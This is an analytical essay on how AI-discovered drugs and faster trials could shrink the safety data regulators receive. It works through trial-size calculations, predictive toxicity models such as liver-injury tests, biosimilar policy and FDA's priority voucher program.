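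The best evidence that AI produces less toxic molecules comes from phase 1 trials. In the BCG analysis, 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. FDA's figure for ordinary drugs is about 70 percent, which makes the advantage look smaller. If 21 of 24 molecules passed, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 68 to 97 percent, so the true rate could be as low as FDA's figure. Passing phase 1 also shows only that a few dozen people tolerated the drug for a short time.

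### Recruiting patients and writing documents

Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs their trials, claims AI can cut trial time by up to half. Perrigo (2026) explains in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* that the savings come from administrative work such as recruiting patients and preparing regulatory filings. The company does not use AI to shorten the time patients spend taking the drug.

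Insilico's trial of rentosertib, its TNIK drug, shows how much time could be saved. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. About 320 patients at 47 centers in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for one year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The trial would then take 37 months, including 12 months of treatment for each patient. To halve the total, Insilico would have to cut recruitment and analysis from 25 months to six or seven, which would be difficult but biologically possible.

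Another company, Generate Biomedicines, gave its asthma antibody GB-0895 to the first phase 3 patient in January 2026. It needs 786 people for each of two trials and expects to finish enrolling them in the first half of 2028.

It is less certain whether AI can deliver such savings. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review that Marc Raynaud and colleagues published that September in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. They expect AI to help researchers recruit participants, organize evidence and decide sooner which treatments deserve further testing, but they want the tools validated before anyone relies on the promised savings.

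Faster recruitment can reduce long-term safety data, even though it doesn't reduce the number of people in a trial or the time each must spend on the drug. This is because slow trials produce unplanned extra follow-up. Suppose a trial enrolls people evenly over 24 months, treats each for at least a year, and lets everyone stay on the drug until the last participant finishes. At month 36, half of the treated patients have taken the drug for more than two years. If AI cuts recruitment to four months, the trial ends at month 16 and nobody has taken the drug for more than 16 months. Only the slower trial could detect a harm like the brain infections that natalizumab caused mostly after two years of treatment.

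Once a trial ends, staff clean the data, analyze them and write the application to the regulator. In *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, an article on Anthropic's projects with drug developers, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, cut the time for one task of this kind, document review, by 89 percent. If a review used to take four weeks, that would save about three and a half weeks, or about 1 percent of the seven years that a drug typically spends in human testing. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which covers partnerships with six organizations, acknowledges that the model needs further improvement to realize AI's potential in medicine.

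Drug companies also use AI to monitor drug safety (pharmacovigilance). Pfizer uses it to summarize thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, describes the benefits of AI across the company as gradual but does not quantify them.

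Summaries help staff get through reports of harm, but only once someone has sent those reports. In Onakpoya and colleagues' review of withdrawn drugs, the first report of a harm typically took years to appear, and withdrawal took years more. AI could probably shorten the time between the first report and withdrawal by helping people connect scattered cases, although regulators and companies spent part of that time deciding what to do.

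AI has not yet increased the number of new drugs approved each year. Perrigo notes that the FDA still approves about 50, as it did before the AI boom. This is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because most drugs approved today began development before the current tools existed.

### The first AI drugs in late trials

As of October 2026, FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. FDA is reviewing the application and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

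Even Nimbus doesn't quite consider zasocitinib an AI drug. Its scientists used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target biologists already knew. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. FDA approval would be better evidence that computers can help design a good molecule than that AI can work out what causes a disease, though people would probably call it a victory for AI anyway.

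Rentosertib fits the label better, because generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In its phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and the improvement may not last. The phase 3 trial will test the drug for a year. One of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after that trial starts, if all goes well.

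Other AI drugs have failed, usually because they didn't help patients enough. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, reported in September 2024 that its drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels was safe but showed little sign of working. The following May it shelved three drugs, a decision it called "data-driven" (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*). Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug design spinout, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet started a human trial.

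The failures fit the BCG figures. AI-designed molecules seem to do well in tests of whether people can tolerate them, but no better than average in tests of whether they treat the disease. BCG estimates that AI roughly doubles a molecule's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. All of that gain comes from phase 1, since BCG assumed ordinary success rates in phase 3.

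### Could a trial take one year?

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei in an interview that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast." Patel then asked him to suppose they took a year.

The researcher Ruxandra Teslo criticized this exchange in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. In the official transcript it comes from Patel, but it fairly reflects Amodei's views. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he mentions delays of about a year "end-to-end for a drug" and considers them compatible with 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

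Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but the company must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome the drug is meant to change.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Scientists have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 84 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. These trials are still slow despite their high success rate. They typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are rare and unpredictable even in women at high risk, so researchers have to wait for enough fractures to compare the groups. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

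Teslo also argues that AI depends on the trials it is supposed to speed up. Developers train most of their models on data from cells and animals, which are a poor guide to people. Predicting a trial's result with near certainty would take much more human data, most of which would have to come from trials.

Amodei's written argument is better than the exchange with Patel suggests. He blames much of the slowness of trials on having to evaluate drugs that "barely work." The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug with a large effect would stand out in a much smaller trial.

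This is a claim about the size of a drug's effect, which Teslo's two variables leave out. A drug can be almost certain to work but have only a small effect. Osteoporosis trials often succeed, yet they need thousands of people because a new drug has to improve on existing care and usually does so only modestly. These trials are good evidence that a drug likely to work can still need a long trial, but they don't show that a drug with a much larger effect would need one.

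Amodei also cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 to show that development goes faster when a product works really well. They took nine months, and he thinks about two should have been enough. Faster access would have saved many lives, and the main Pfizer trial was unlikely to reveal the risk of heart inflammation in young men anyway. But two months would have left almost no time for the large trials that showed the vaccines worked. Confidence in the vaccines could not have replaced those trials, since hydroxychloroquine also had confident supporters before anyone had tested it properly.

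His other example, accelerated approval, is weaker. Some drugs approved this way, such as imatinib, worked very well. But in nearly half of the early-approved cancer uses that Naci and colleagues studied, the drug did not improve survival, and FDA had approved those uses quickly too.

### What a stronger drug does to the safety data

We can test Amodei's argument on Teslo's example. Suppose 6 percent of women would have a fracture over three years without a new drug, or 2 percent in one year. The formula for the trial size needed to detect a harm also works for a benefit, and we use the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If the drug prevents a fifth of fractures, a three-year trial needs about 5,570 women in each group, or 11,100 in total, which is within Teslo's range.

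If AI helps scientists design a drug that prevents four-fifths of fractures, a three-year trial would need only 235 women in each group. The company would probably prefer to enroll more women and finish sooner, and with 726 in each group it could show the benefit in one year. So Amodei is right that a sufficiently powerful drug can make a trial shorter as well as smaller, even for a disease with rare outcomes.

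A smaller trial provides less safety evidence. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the trial includes at least one case of a harm that affects 1 woman in 1,000.

| Trial | Women on the drug | Person-years on the drug | Harm that appears in the first year | Harm that appears only in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a fifth of fractures, three years | 5,570 | 16,700 | over 99% | over 99% |
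| Prevents four-fifths, three years | 235 | 705 | 21% | 21% |
| Prevents four-fifths, one year | 726 | 726 | 52% | 0% |

The general rule follows from the formula. Let p₁ be the risk of a bad outcome without the drug and p₂ the risk with it. The number of people needed in each group, n, falls roughly with the square of the difference between them. The limit from the rule of three, 3/n, therefore rises with the same square:

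$$n \propto \frac{1}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \qquad \frac{3}{n} \propto (p_1-p_2)^2$$

If the benefit doubles, the trial needs about a quarter as many people, and a harm four times as common can escape notice.

In the interview with Patel, Amodei predicted that AI would bring many drugs whose safety and efficacy are "really crisp and clear," and asked whether they would need all the machinery built for weaker ones. Efficacy can be clear after a small trial, because a very effective drug helps most patients or prevents most of the bad outcomes. Safety can't become clear in the same way, because the number of women who must take a fracture drug before one has a rare liver injury doesn't depend on how well the drug prevents fractures.

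Regulators wouldn't have to lower any standard for this to happen. The ICH E1 guideline recommends testing a drug on about 1,500 people, 100 of them for a year. The trial of the powerful drug would treat 726 women for a year, about seven times the recommended number, and the company could reach 1,500 with another 774 people from other trials. That total is about a quarter of the number who took the weak drug in its trial. Much of what doctors know about the safety of older drugs comes from trials that had to be large because the drugs had weak effects.

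Amodei's best reply would be that a larger benefit justifies more uncertainty about harm. Over three years, the powerful drug would prevent 48 fractures per 1,000 women and the weak one 12. If none of the 726 women in the one-year trial had a particular serious reaction, its true rate in the first year is probably below about 4 in 1,000. Many women would sensibly accept that risk for 36 fewer fractures per 1,000 women. But the trial would provide no evidence about the third year, and women with weak bones may need a drug for much longer than three years.

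The reply is strongest when the disease is as bad as the worst side effect, as it is for patients with pulmonary fibrosis. If half of the 320 patients in the rentosertib trial take the drug and none of them has a particular serious reaction, the reaction could still affect 1 patient in 53. Someone whose lungs are failing may gladly accept that risk.

It would not be worthwhile for psoriasis, which rarely threatens life. With success rates of 70 percent on zasocitinib and 12 percent on placebo, the formula gives only about 10 people per group. The formula is crude for groups that small, but even a trial with 20 people in each would almost certainly show that the drug clears skin. The ICH E1 recommendation therefore has far more effect on how many people are tested than the need to prove a benefit does. No such recommendation exists for life-threatening diseases.

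A powerful drug can also make the next trial larger. Suppose the drug that prevents four-fifths of fractures becomes the standard treatment, and a competitor wants to show that its drug halves the remaining fractures. The trial would need about 3,900 women in each group to detect a fall in three-year risk from 1.2 percent to 0.6 percent. So the safety database is likely to shrink most for the first powerful drug against a disease, which is also the one most likely to work in an unfamiliar way.

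Financial incentives may also favor diseases with shorter trials. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Teslo, found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumors. FDA accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumors, so trials for blood cancers could be shorter. If AI produces many good drug candidates while trials stay expensive, companies will have even more reason to choose diseases in which they can prove a benefit quickly. Trials for those diseases are likely to end before late harms appear.

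## Could better prediction have replaced the waiting?

Ending a trial early would be safer if an AI could predict the harms that the trial never observes. Suppose a future AI understands human biology far better than any scientist and has access to every paper and trial record. It would still have to reason from evidence. If everything recorded by the day of approval fits a risk of 1 in 1,000 as well as it fits a risk of 1 in 100,000, nobody can tell which is right by thinking harder. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

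$$\frac{P(\text{high risk}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{low risk}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{high risk})}{P(\text{low risk})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{high risk})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{low risk})}$$

When the evidence is equally likely either way, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. But a better reasoner might spot clues that everyone else had missed, or think of a laboratory experiment that would produce new evidence within weeks. A harm that surprised doctors may therefore have been predictable.

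### Fialuridine

In 1993, 15 people with hepatitis B joined a trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug they were supposed to take for six months. For eight weeks, virus levels fell and patients had few side effects. Then some patients' livers began to fail. The researchers had stopped the trial by week 13, but the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. Seven had liver failure. Five of them died, and two survived with transplants.

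*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) reports that animal tests had given no warning. Rats had taken about 2,000 times the highest human dose for 30 days without significant damage, and dogs had taken 12 times the human dose for 90 days. A National Academy of Sciences review later concluded that nothing in the animal data had pointed to the disaster.

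Four shorter human trials had looked safe too, according to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports no liver damage among 67 patients who took the drug for two to four weeks. But within six months, three people had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. A later review gave delayed poisoning by the drug as the suspected cause. The deaths were easy to misread because people with hepatitis B sometimes die of liver disease without taking the drug.

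Scientists later worked out that fialuridine blocks the enzyme that copies DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so cells slowly run out of energy. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that human mitochondria have a transporter for the drug that mouse mitochondria lack, which may explain why the drug didn't harm mice.

Several laboratory models can now detect fialuridine's toxicity to the liver. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* describes a cell culture in which the drug was at least 20 times as toxic to human liver cells as to rat cells. Xu and colleagues gave fialuridine to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. On a very high dose, all 15 became severely ill within days and one died, whereas ordinary mice took the same dose for two weeks without liver damage. At ten times the human dose, blood tests showed liver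 injury in the mice with human cells within 14 days. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that is safe for the liver, did not harm them.

A modern laboratory could probably have detected fialuridine's toxicity. But the mouse study came 21 years after the trial, and its scientists already knew which drug to test, which organ to examine and which species' cells to use. It is much harder to show that a test would detect a similarly dangerous new drug, whose effects on people are still unknown.

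### Four questions about twelve harms

Four questions help to separate the harms that prediction could have prevented from those it could not:

- Did anyone know the mechanism at approval?
- Did data exist from which someone could have inferred the harm?
- Would the prediction have been sure enough to change a decision?
- Could a short human study have confirmed it?

Here, a "short study" lasts up to a year and enrolls at most about 4,000 people. The answers for fialuridine describe the situation before the 1993 trial, and those for Elevidys the situation before FDA extended its approval to boys who could not walk.

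| Harm | Mechanism? | Data? | Sure enough? | Short study? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fialuridine: liver failure | No | No | No | Yes | Nobody had run the right test on human cells. A three-month trial revealed the harm, but killed five people. |
| Encainide and flecainide: deaths | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Doctors expected the drugs to save lives. A controlled trial showed the opposite in ten months. |
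| Natalizumab: brain infection (PML) | Mostly | Partly | For a warning | No | Biologists knew the virus, but not how often it would strike or that the risk would rise after two years. |
| Ponatinib: blocked arteries | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trial patients were already having clots, so a comparison of doses could have started at once. |
| Tazemetostat: second cancers | Partly | Partly | For closer study | No | A few patients already had second cancers, but most cases took one to three years. |
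| Skysona: blood cancer | Yes | Partly | For a warning | No | Doctors had seen three cases, but only years of follow-up showed how many more would come. |
| PI3K inhibitors: possible extra deaths | Partly | For later drugs | For later drugs | No | Idelalisib's trials gave a warning about similar drugs, but comparing survival takes hundreds of deaths. |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine: clots | No | No | No | No | Doctors had not yet linked the syndrome to vaccines, and it was too rare for any trial. |
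| mRNA vaccines: myocarditis | No | Hardly | No | No | It began within days, but a trial would have needed 28,000 teenage boys. |
| Elevidys: fatal liver failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The label already warned of liver injury, and heavier boys received more virus. |
| Ixchiq: serious illness over 65 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doctors knew that another live vaccine was more dangerous to older people. |
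| Bamlanivimab: loss of effect | Yes | Partly | For a backup plan | No | Laboratories could test mutations, but nobody knew which ones would spread. |

Only ponatinib, Elevidys and Ixchiq have a plain yes in both of the last two columns before the reason. A one-year ponatinib trial with about 170 patients on each dose would have had an 80 percent chance of showing that a lower dose caused fewer arterial events, assuming the first-year event rate that researchers later measured and a 60 percent reduction at the lower dose. In all three cases, doctors already had most of the information they needed. AI might have helped make the case for the studies sooner, but the companies and FDA could have arranged them without it.

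With natalizumab, tazemetostat and Skysona, an AI could have identified the danger but would have had trouble estimating how common it was. The frequency determines who should take the drug. A brain infection in 1 patient in 100,000 would hardly affect the use of a good MS drug, but 1 in 100 would rule it out for most people. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine was a harder case. A brilliant immunologist might have suspected that it could cause clotting, but still wouldn't have known whether to expect this in 1 person in 1,000 or 1 in 300,000.

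The table makes prediction look easier than it was, because we already know which harms occurred. In 2004, a biologist could have listed many infections that a drug like natalizumab might cause, including PML. To judge such forecasts fairly, we would also have to count the predicted harms that never occurred. But the table also hides some of prediction's successes, because it includes only products that passed the laboratory tests of their day and omits the molecules that chemists dropped because a test predicted trouble.

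### How well do current tests predict liver damage?

Liver damage is a good place to look for better prediction because the usual tests often miss it. Evangelista, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning-Based Models to Predict Drug-Induced Liver Injury (DILI)* that traditional tests miss up to 40 to 45 percent of cases before human trials. Two figures describe how good a test is: its sensitivity, the share of harmful drugs it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe drugs it clears.

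One of the best results comes from ToxPredictor, a model made by the biotech company Cellarity and described in *A large-scale human toxicogenomics resource for drug-induced liver injury prediction* (2025). Bergen, Kodella and colleagues exposed human liver cells to 300 drugs for 24 hours and measured which genes became more or less active. They trained the model on most of these drugs and kept 51 for a blind test. ToxPredictor flagged 29 of the 33 harmful drugs (88 percent) and cleared all 14 safe ones. The other four drugs had no settled label.

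The model had never seen these drugs, but the company already knew how most of them affect people when it chose them, and it deliberately included many that had failed or left the market. The test also had only 14 safe drugs, so although the model wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19 percent. In a larger check, the model was repeatedly trained on part of the library and tested on the rest. It flagged 110 of 144 harmful drugs and wrongly flagged 8 of 66 safe ones.

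Models that use only a drug's chemical structure did much worse. Bergen and colleagues tested three of them on more than 300 other drugs and found specificities of 28 to 37 percent, with false alarms for biotin and vitamin D. Cellarity benefits if rival models perform poorly, but a university hospital group also got disappointing results. Yang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *MechTox*, sorted 512 drugs into three levels of concern and tested each model on chemical families absent from its training data. The best of their four main models assigned 47 percent of drugs to the right level. Assigning every drug to the middle level would have been right for 46 percent.

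That comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because they had learned something about the order of the categories. On a measure that also gives credit for near misses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.29. But on two sets of drugs from outside the original list (196 and 96 drugs), the models ranked a harmful drug above a safe one only 41 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

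Organ chips are small devices in which living human cells sit beside channels of flowing liquid. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 27 known drugs on 870 chips made by Emulate, which ran the study. The staff who dosed the chips and read the results did not know which drug was which. Using a cutoff from earlier research, the chips identified 12 of the 15 harmful drugs among 18 tested on cells from two donors.

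The team then corrected for how drugs bind to proteins in blood and chose a new cutoff, which raised the count to 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, or 87 percent. Because they chose the cutoff that worked best on these same drugs, the 87 percent does not measure how well the chips would do on new ones. Neither analysis produced a false alarm, but only three of the 18 drugs were safe, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63 percent. The chips detected fialuridine at concentrations similar to those in patients' blood, while ToxPredictor missed it.

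The closest thing to a simulated patient is a "clinical trial in a dish." In *AI-enhanced clinical trial-in-a-dish platform for improved DILI risk classification*, Cherradi, Roux and colleagues (2026) grew balls of liver-like cells in blood serum from 50 to 80 healthy donors, so that each ball represented one person. Their company's algorithm then estimated how many of these simulated people a drug would injure and how badly. It separated low-risk from high-risk drugs in a panel of nine, but doctors already knew the effects of all nine, and nine drugs are too few to give a useful error rate. All the balls also came from the same cell lines, so they can't reproduce inherited differences between people's livers.

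The researchers did make real forecasts for three breast cancer patients taking ribociclib. They correctly predicted severe liver injury in one and none in the other two, but coin flips would get all three right one time in eight.

### What would a good test justify?

Suppose 5 percent of new drugs carry a certain harm, and a test for it has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. Out of 1,000 drugs, 50 carry the harm, and the test flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 drugs without it. So 45 of the 140 flagged drugs (32 percent) carry the harm, as do five of the 860 cleared drugs (0.6 percent).

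A 32 percent chance of harm is enough reason for a chemist with twenty similar molecules to choose a different one. Later in development, when a company has a single promising drug for a fatal disease, abandoning it would be a mistake about two times out of three. The warning would instead justify frequent liver tests in the trial, a lower starting dose or another laboratory experiment.

The 0.6 percent figure is a good reason to begin human trials, and perhaps to spend less of their budget looking for that harm. It doesn't justify leaving the harm unmonitored once the drug is on sale. If each harmful drug injures 1 user in 1,000 and every drug reaches a million people, the five missed drugs will injure 5,000 people in total.

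Most drugs could also cause more than one kind of harm. If there were 12 unrelated harms, each caused by 5 percent of drugs and each with its own test of this quality, a drug that passed all 12 tests would still have a 7 percent chance of causing at least one of the harms. And 72 percent of drugs that cause none of these harms would fail at least one test.

The next table shows the same calculation for some of the results above and for a far better test, again assuming that 5 percent of drugs are harmful.

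| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful share of flagged drugs | Harmful share of cleared drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| ToxPredictor, larger check | 76% | 88% | 25% | 1.4% |
| ToxPredictor, very rare injuries | 45% | 88% | 16% | 3.2% |
| DILIPredictor, chemical structure only | 80% | 29% | 6% | 3.5% |
| A far better test | 99% | 99% | 84% | 0.05% |

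A warning from DILIPredictor raises the chance of harm only from 5 to 6 percent. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* describes a similar model that flagged 90.9 percent of the candidates that had failed trials because of liver damage, but was right about only 63.1 percent of drugs overall. A model can reach a similarly high detection rate by flagging nearly every drug.

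ToxPredictor is weakest on the injuries that trials also miss. It flagged 29 of 65 drugs for which doctors had published only a few cases of injury. If it did not flag a drug, the chance that the drug causes such an injury would fall only from 5 percent to 3.2 percent.

With the far better test, a company could reasonably drop most flagged drugs and rely heavily on a clean result. An AI could mathematically reach 99 percent, but confirming that it had would be difficult.

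### The case for prediction

Some late harms have early causes that a model can detect before the injury appears. Ximelagatran, a drug against blood clots, looked safe for the liver in people who took it for less than 12 days. Cherradi and colleagues report that when patients took it for more than 35 days, 7.9 percent had a marked rise in liver enzymes. The model ToxPredictor flagged the drug using cells exposed to it for just 24 hours, which was possible because gene activity changes well before cells die.

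ToxPredictor also flagged evobrutinib, BMS-986142 and TAK-875, three drugs that companies had taken into phase 3 trials after clean animal tests. All three trials ended because of liver injuries. If the model had existed then and the companies had believed it, they might have spared those patients and avoided years of work on drugs that never reached the market. This is hindsight again, but the drugs were not in the model's training data.

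Human genetics is another way to avoid the wait. *A genomic-led strategy to anticipate drug safety effects* uses links between genes and liver measurements to work out how drugs might cause different kinds of liver injury. Some people are born with a less active version of the protein that a new drug is meant to block. If they reach 60 with no more liver disease than other people, blocking the protein is probably safe for the liver in the long run, and researchers can learn this without waiting 60 years. But this evidence can't predict harm that the drug causes by acting on something other than that protein, as fialuridine did when it damaged mitochondria.

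Uncertain predictions can also save time by helping researchers decide whom to study and what to measure. A trial that measures everything in everyone is slow and expensive. If researchers predict that older people may react badly to a live vaccine, the company can enroll older people and watch for those reactions in the first week. Delaying a drug that works leads to deaths, so even a modest improvement in these choices is worth having.

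### Why the models still need patients

Models learn what is harmful from drugs that have already harmed people. Every drug marked as dangerous on a list of liver risks is there because patients took it and doctors noticed the damage. Yang and colleagues started with 1,336 drug records from one such US list, but only 512 had all the data and clear labels their main analysis needed. The labels give only a level of concern, not how many patients fell ill at which dose, so even a very capable model couldn't learn those frequencies from them.

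Laboratories can quickly produce more animal data, but the data may not help much. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, examined 83 drugs tested in rodents with acute injuries and then in people. Only three became the first drug of their kind approved for the injury. That result concerns benefit in one field of medicine, so it doesn't give the error rate for safety tests. Human cells are a better source, though they need the right conditions. Ewart and colleagues left one drug, pemoline, out of their test because it harms the liver through the immune system, and their chip might have needed more kinds of immune cell to detect that harm.

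Prediction is hardest for new kinds of drugs, because past patients provide the least guidance about them. Yet AI is most valuable when it finds treatments that work in ways nobody has tried. Yang and colleagues got near-random results on unfamiliar drugs, which is a warning about today's models. A better AI would reason from biology instead of from similarity to known drugs, and might do well on drugs unlike any before them, but we would still need some way to know when to trust it.

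Checking a model's predictions of long-term safety means waiting. By the rule of three, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the drugs a model clears will cause a given harm, we need about 300 cleared drugs, none of which causes it. FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so collecting 300 would take six years even if the model cleared every one. If the harm takes three years to appear, the check would take nine years. If AI raised approvals to 500 a year, we could collect 300 drugs in about seven months, but the check would still take more than three and a half years.

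Developers can test a model's predictions on old drugs, whose long-term effects are on record. That works for a model trained only on data from laboratory cells. The test is less convincing for an AI trained on the medical literature, because when it predicts that natalizumab causes PML, it may be repeating a published finding. Training it only on papers published before 2004 would solve this, but would also remove much of the knowledge that was supposed to improve its predictions.

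Once a model has a long record of correct predictions, regulators don't need to repeat the full wait for every drug. They already accept LDL cholesterol as a predictor of heart attacks on this basis. But they can rely on the record only for drugs similar to those in it.

### Biosimilars: where analysis has replaced trials

Biosimilars show that regulators can drop a human trial when other evidence answers the same question. The maker of a biosimilar, a near copy of a biologic medicine, traditionally had to run a trial comparing how well the copy and the original worked. In October 2025, FDA issued draft guidance that would make many of these trials unnecessary, according to GaBI's *US guidance to remove biosimilar comparative efficacy studies* (2026). The maker would instead rely on detailed laboratory comparisons and a study of how people's bodies absorb and clear the two products.

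The agency estimates that this could save two to four years and up to $150 million, as FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* reports. Exceptions include products that act only in one part of the body, according to RAPS, because measuring them in the blood may reveal little.

The evidence for the change is strong. Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, reviewed more than 600 biosimilar studies. No product that had proved similar in the laboratory ever failed a trial comparing its effectiveness with the original's, according to *Non-signaling protein therapeutics*. The trials therefore added little to the laboratory evidence. The lack of failures may be due as much to the trials' weakness as to the accuracy of the laboratory work, because patients vary so much that a trial can easily miss a small difference between two products.

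However, *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* notes that some scientists and companies see these trials as an essential safety net, particularly for products with little experience on the market. *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies that make biosimilars support the plan, while the trade group for makers of original drugs takes a different position, and both sides have money at stake.

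In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Niazi and the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein argue more broadly that FDA should say which uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and accept a validated model or a smaller study whenever that would resolve it. They contrast biosimilars with a drug that attacks Alzheimer's disease through an untested mechanism, which they think would need a real trial.

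This is a sensible rule, but biosimilars are an unusually easy case. By the time a company copies a medicine, many patients have taken the original for years and doctors know its common and rare side effects. Laboratory tests only have to show that the copy is the same, so that what people learned from those patients applies to it too. The tests could not have produced that knowledge, and a drug with a new mechanism has no earlier patients to learn from.

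### Four kinds of safety knowledge

What regulators need to know about a drug falls into four groups, according to what it takes to find out.

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | What could bring it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis can supply it | Whether a copy matches the original; whether a drug poisons human liver cells; whether a known mutation stops an antibody from working | Better models and more laboratory experiments |
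| It needs many people | How often a vaccine causes clots or heart inflammation | Faster recruitment, or wider use with good records |
| It needs time | How the risk of PML changes after two years; how many boys develop blood cancer years after gene therapy | An early marker that patients have already shown to be reliable |
| It depends on how people and the world behave | Which virus variants spread; who receives a vaccine; whether doctors follow a warning | Repeated observation, because the answer can change |

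Many harms belong in more than one row. Doctors needed both thousands of patients and years of treatment to estimate the risk of PML. The antibody test for the JC virus then moved part of the problem into the first row, because a laboratory could estimate a patient's risk before treatment. Medical progress often moves questions up the table in this way, and AI should speed that up.

The last row is the least likely to become empty as prediction improves, because it concerns who takes a drug rather than biology. A perfect model of the human body could have predicted what Ixchiq would do to an 80-year-old man with the wrong antibodies. But to know how many people the vaccine would injure, the company also had to know how many old people would get it.

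## How should drugs be tested, approved and watched when candidates arrive faster?

Since 2025, US health agencies have started several programs to bring drugs to patients sooner. Most speed up paperwork, trial setup or the final review, so regulators still get as much safety data as before. One program also aims to reduce the number of patients in trials, which would give regulators less safety data.

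### Vouchers for a faster review

In June 2025, under then-commissioner Marty Makary, FDA launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program. FDA promised to decide on a few chosen drugs in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities a drug can serve: addressing a public health crisis, providing an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet need, supporting US manufacturing, or improving affordability. The company submits parts of its application early, and a council of senior officials discusses the drug with the review team. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

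By November 2026, FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The 12 include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. Reuters reported that month that FDA had shelved the program and had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, but the health department says the pilot continues.

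These eight months benefit patients without requiring smaller trials. Companies also benefit because they can start selling sooner. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, according to *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*, written by former FDA official Grail Sipes for the Petrie-Flom Center. Sipes warns that FDA has not explained how it chooses voucher recipients and that Congress never specifically authorized the program. Rival companies could sue, as could injured patients who claim that FDA reviewed the risks too hastily.

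Other critics object to the deadline itself. Peter Stein, former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's conference report *DIA*. The consumer group Public Citizen wants FDA to end the program. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) cites a finding that drugs from FDA's expedited programs have a 48 percent higher rate of safety-related label changes. This is weak evidence against quick reviews, because the figure comes from the *BMJ* study that also counted drugs approved on less evidence, and Downing and colleagues found fewer safety actions after short reviews.

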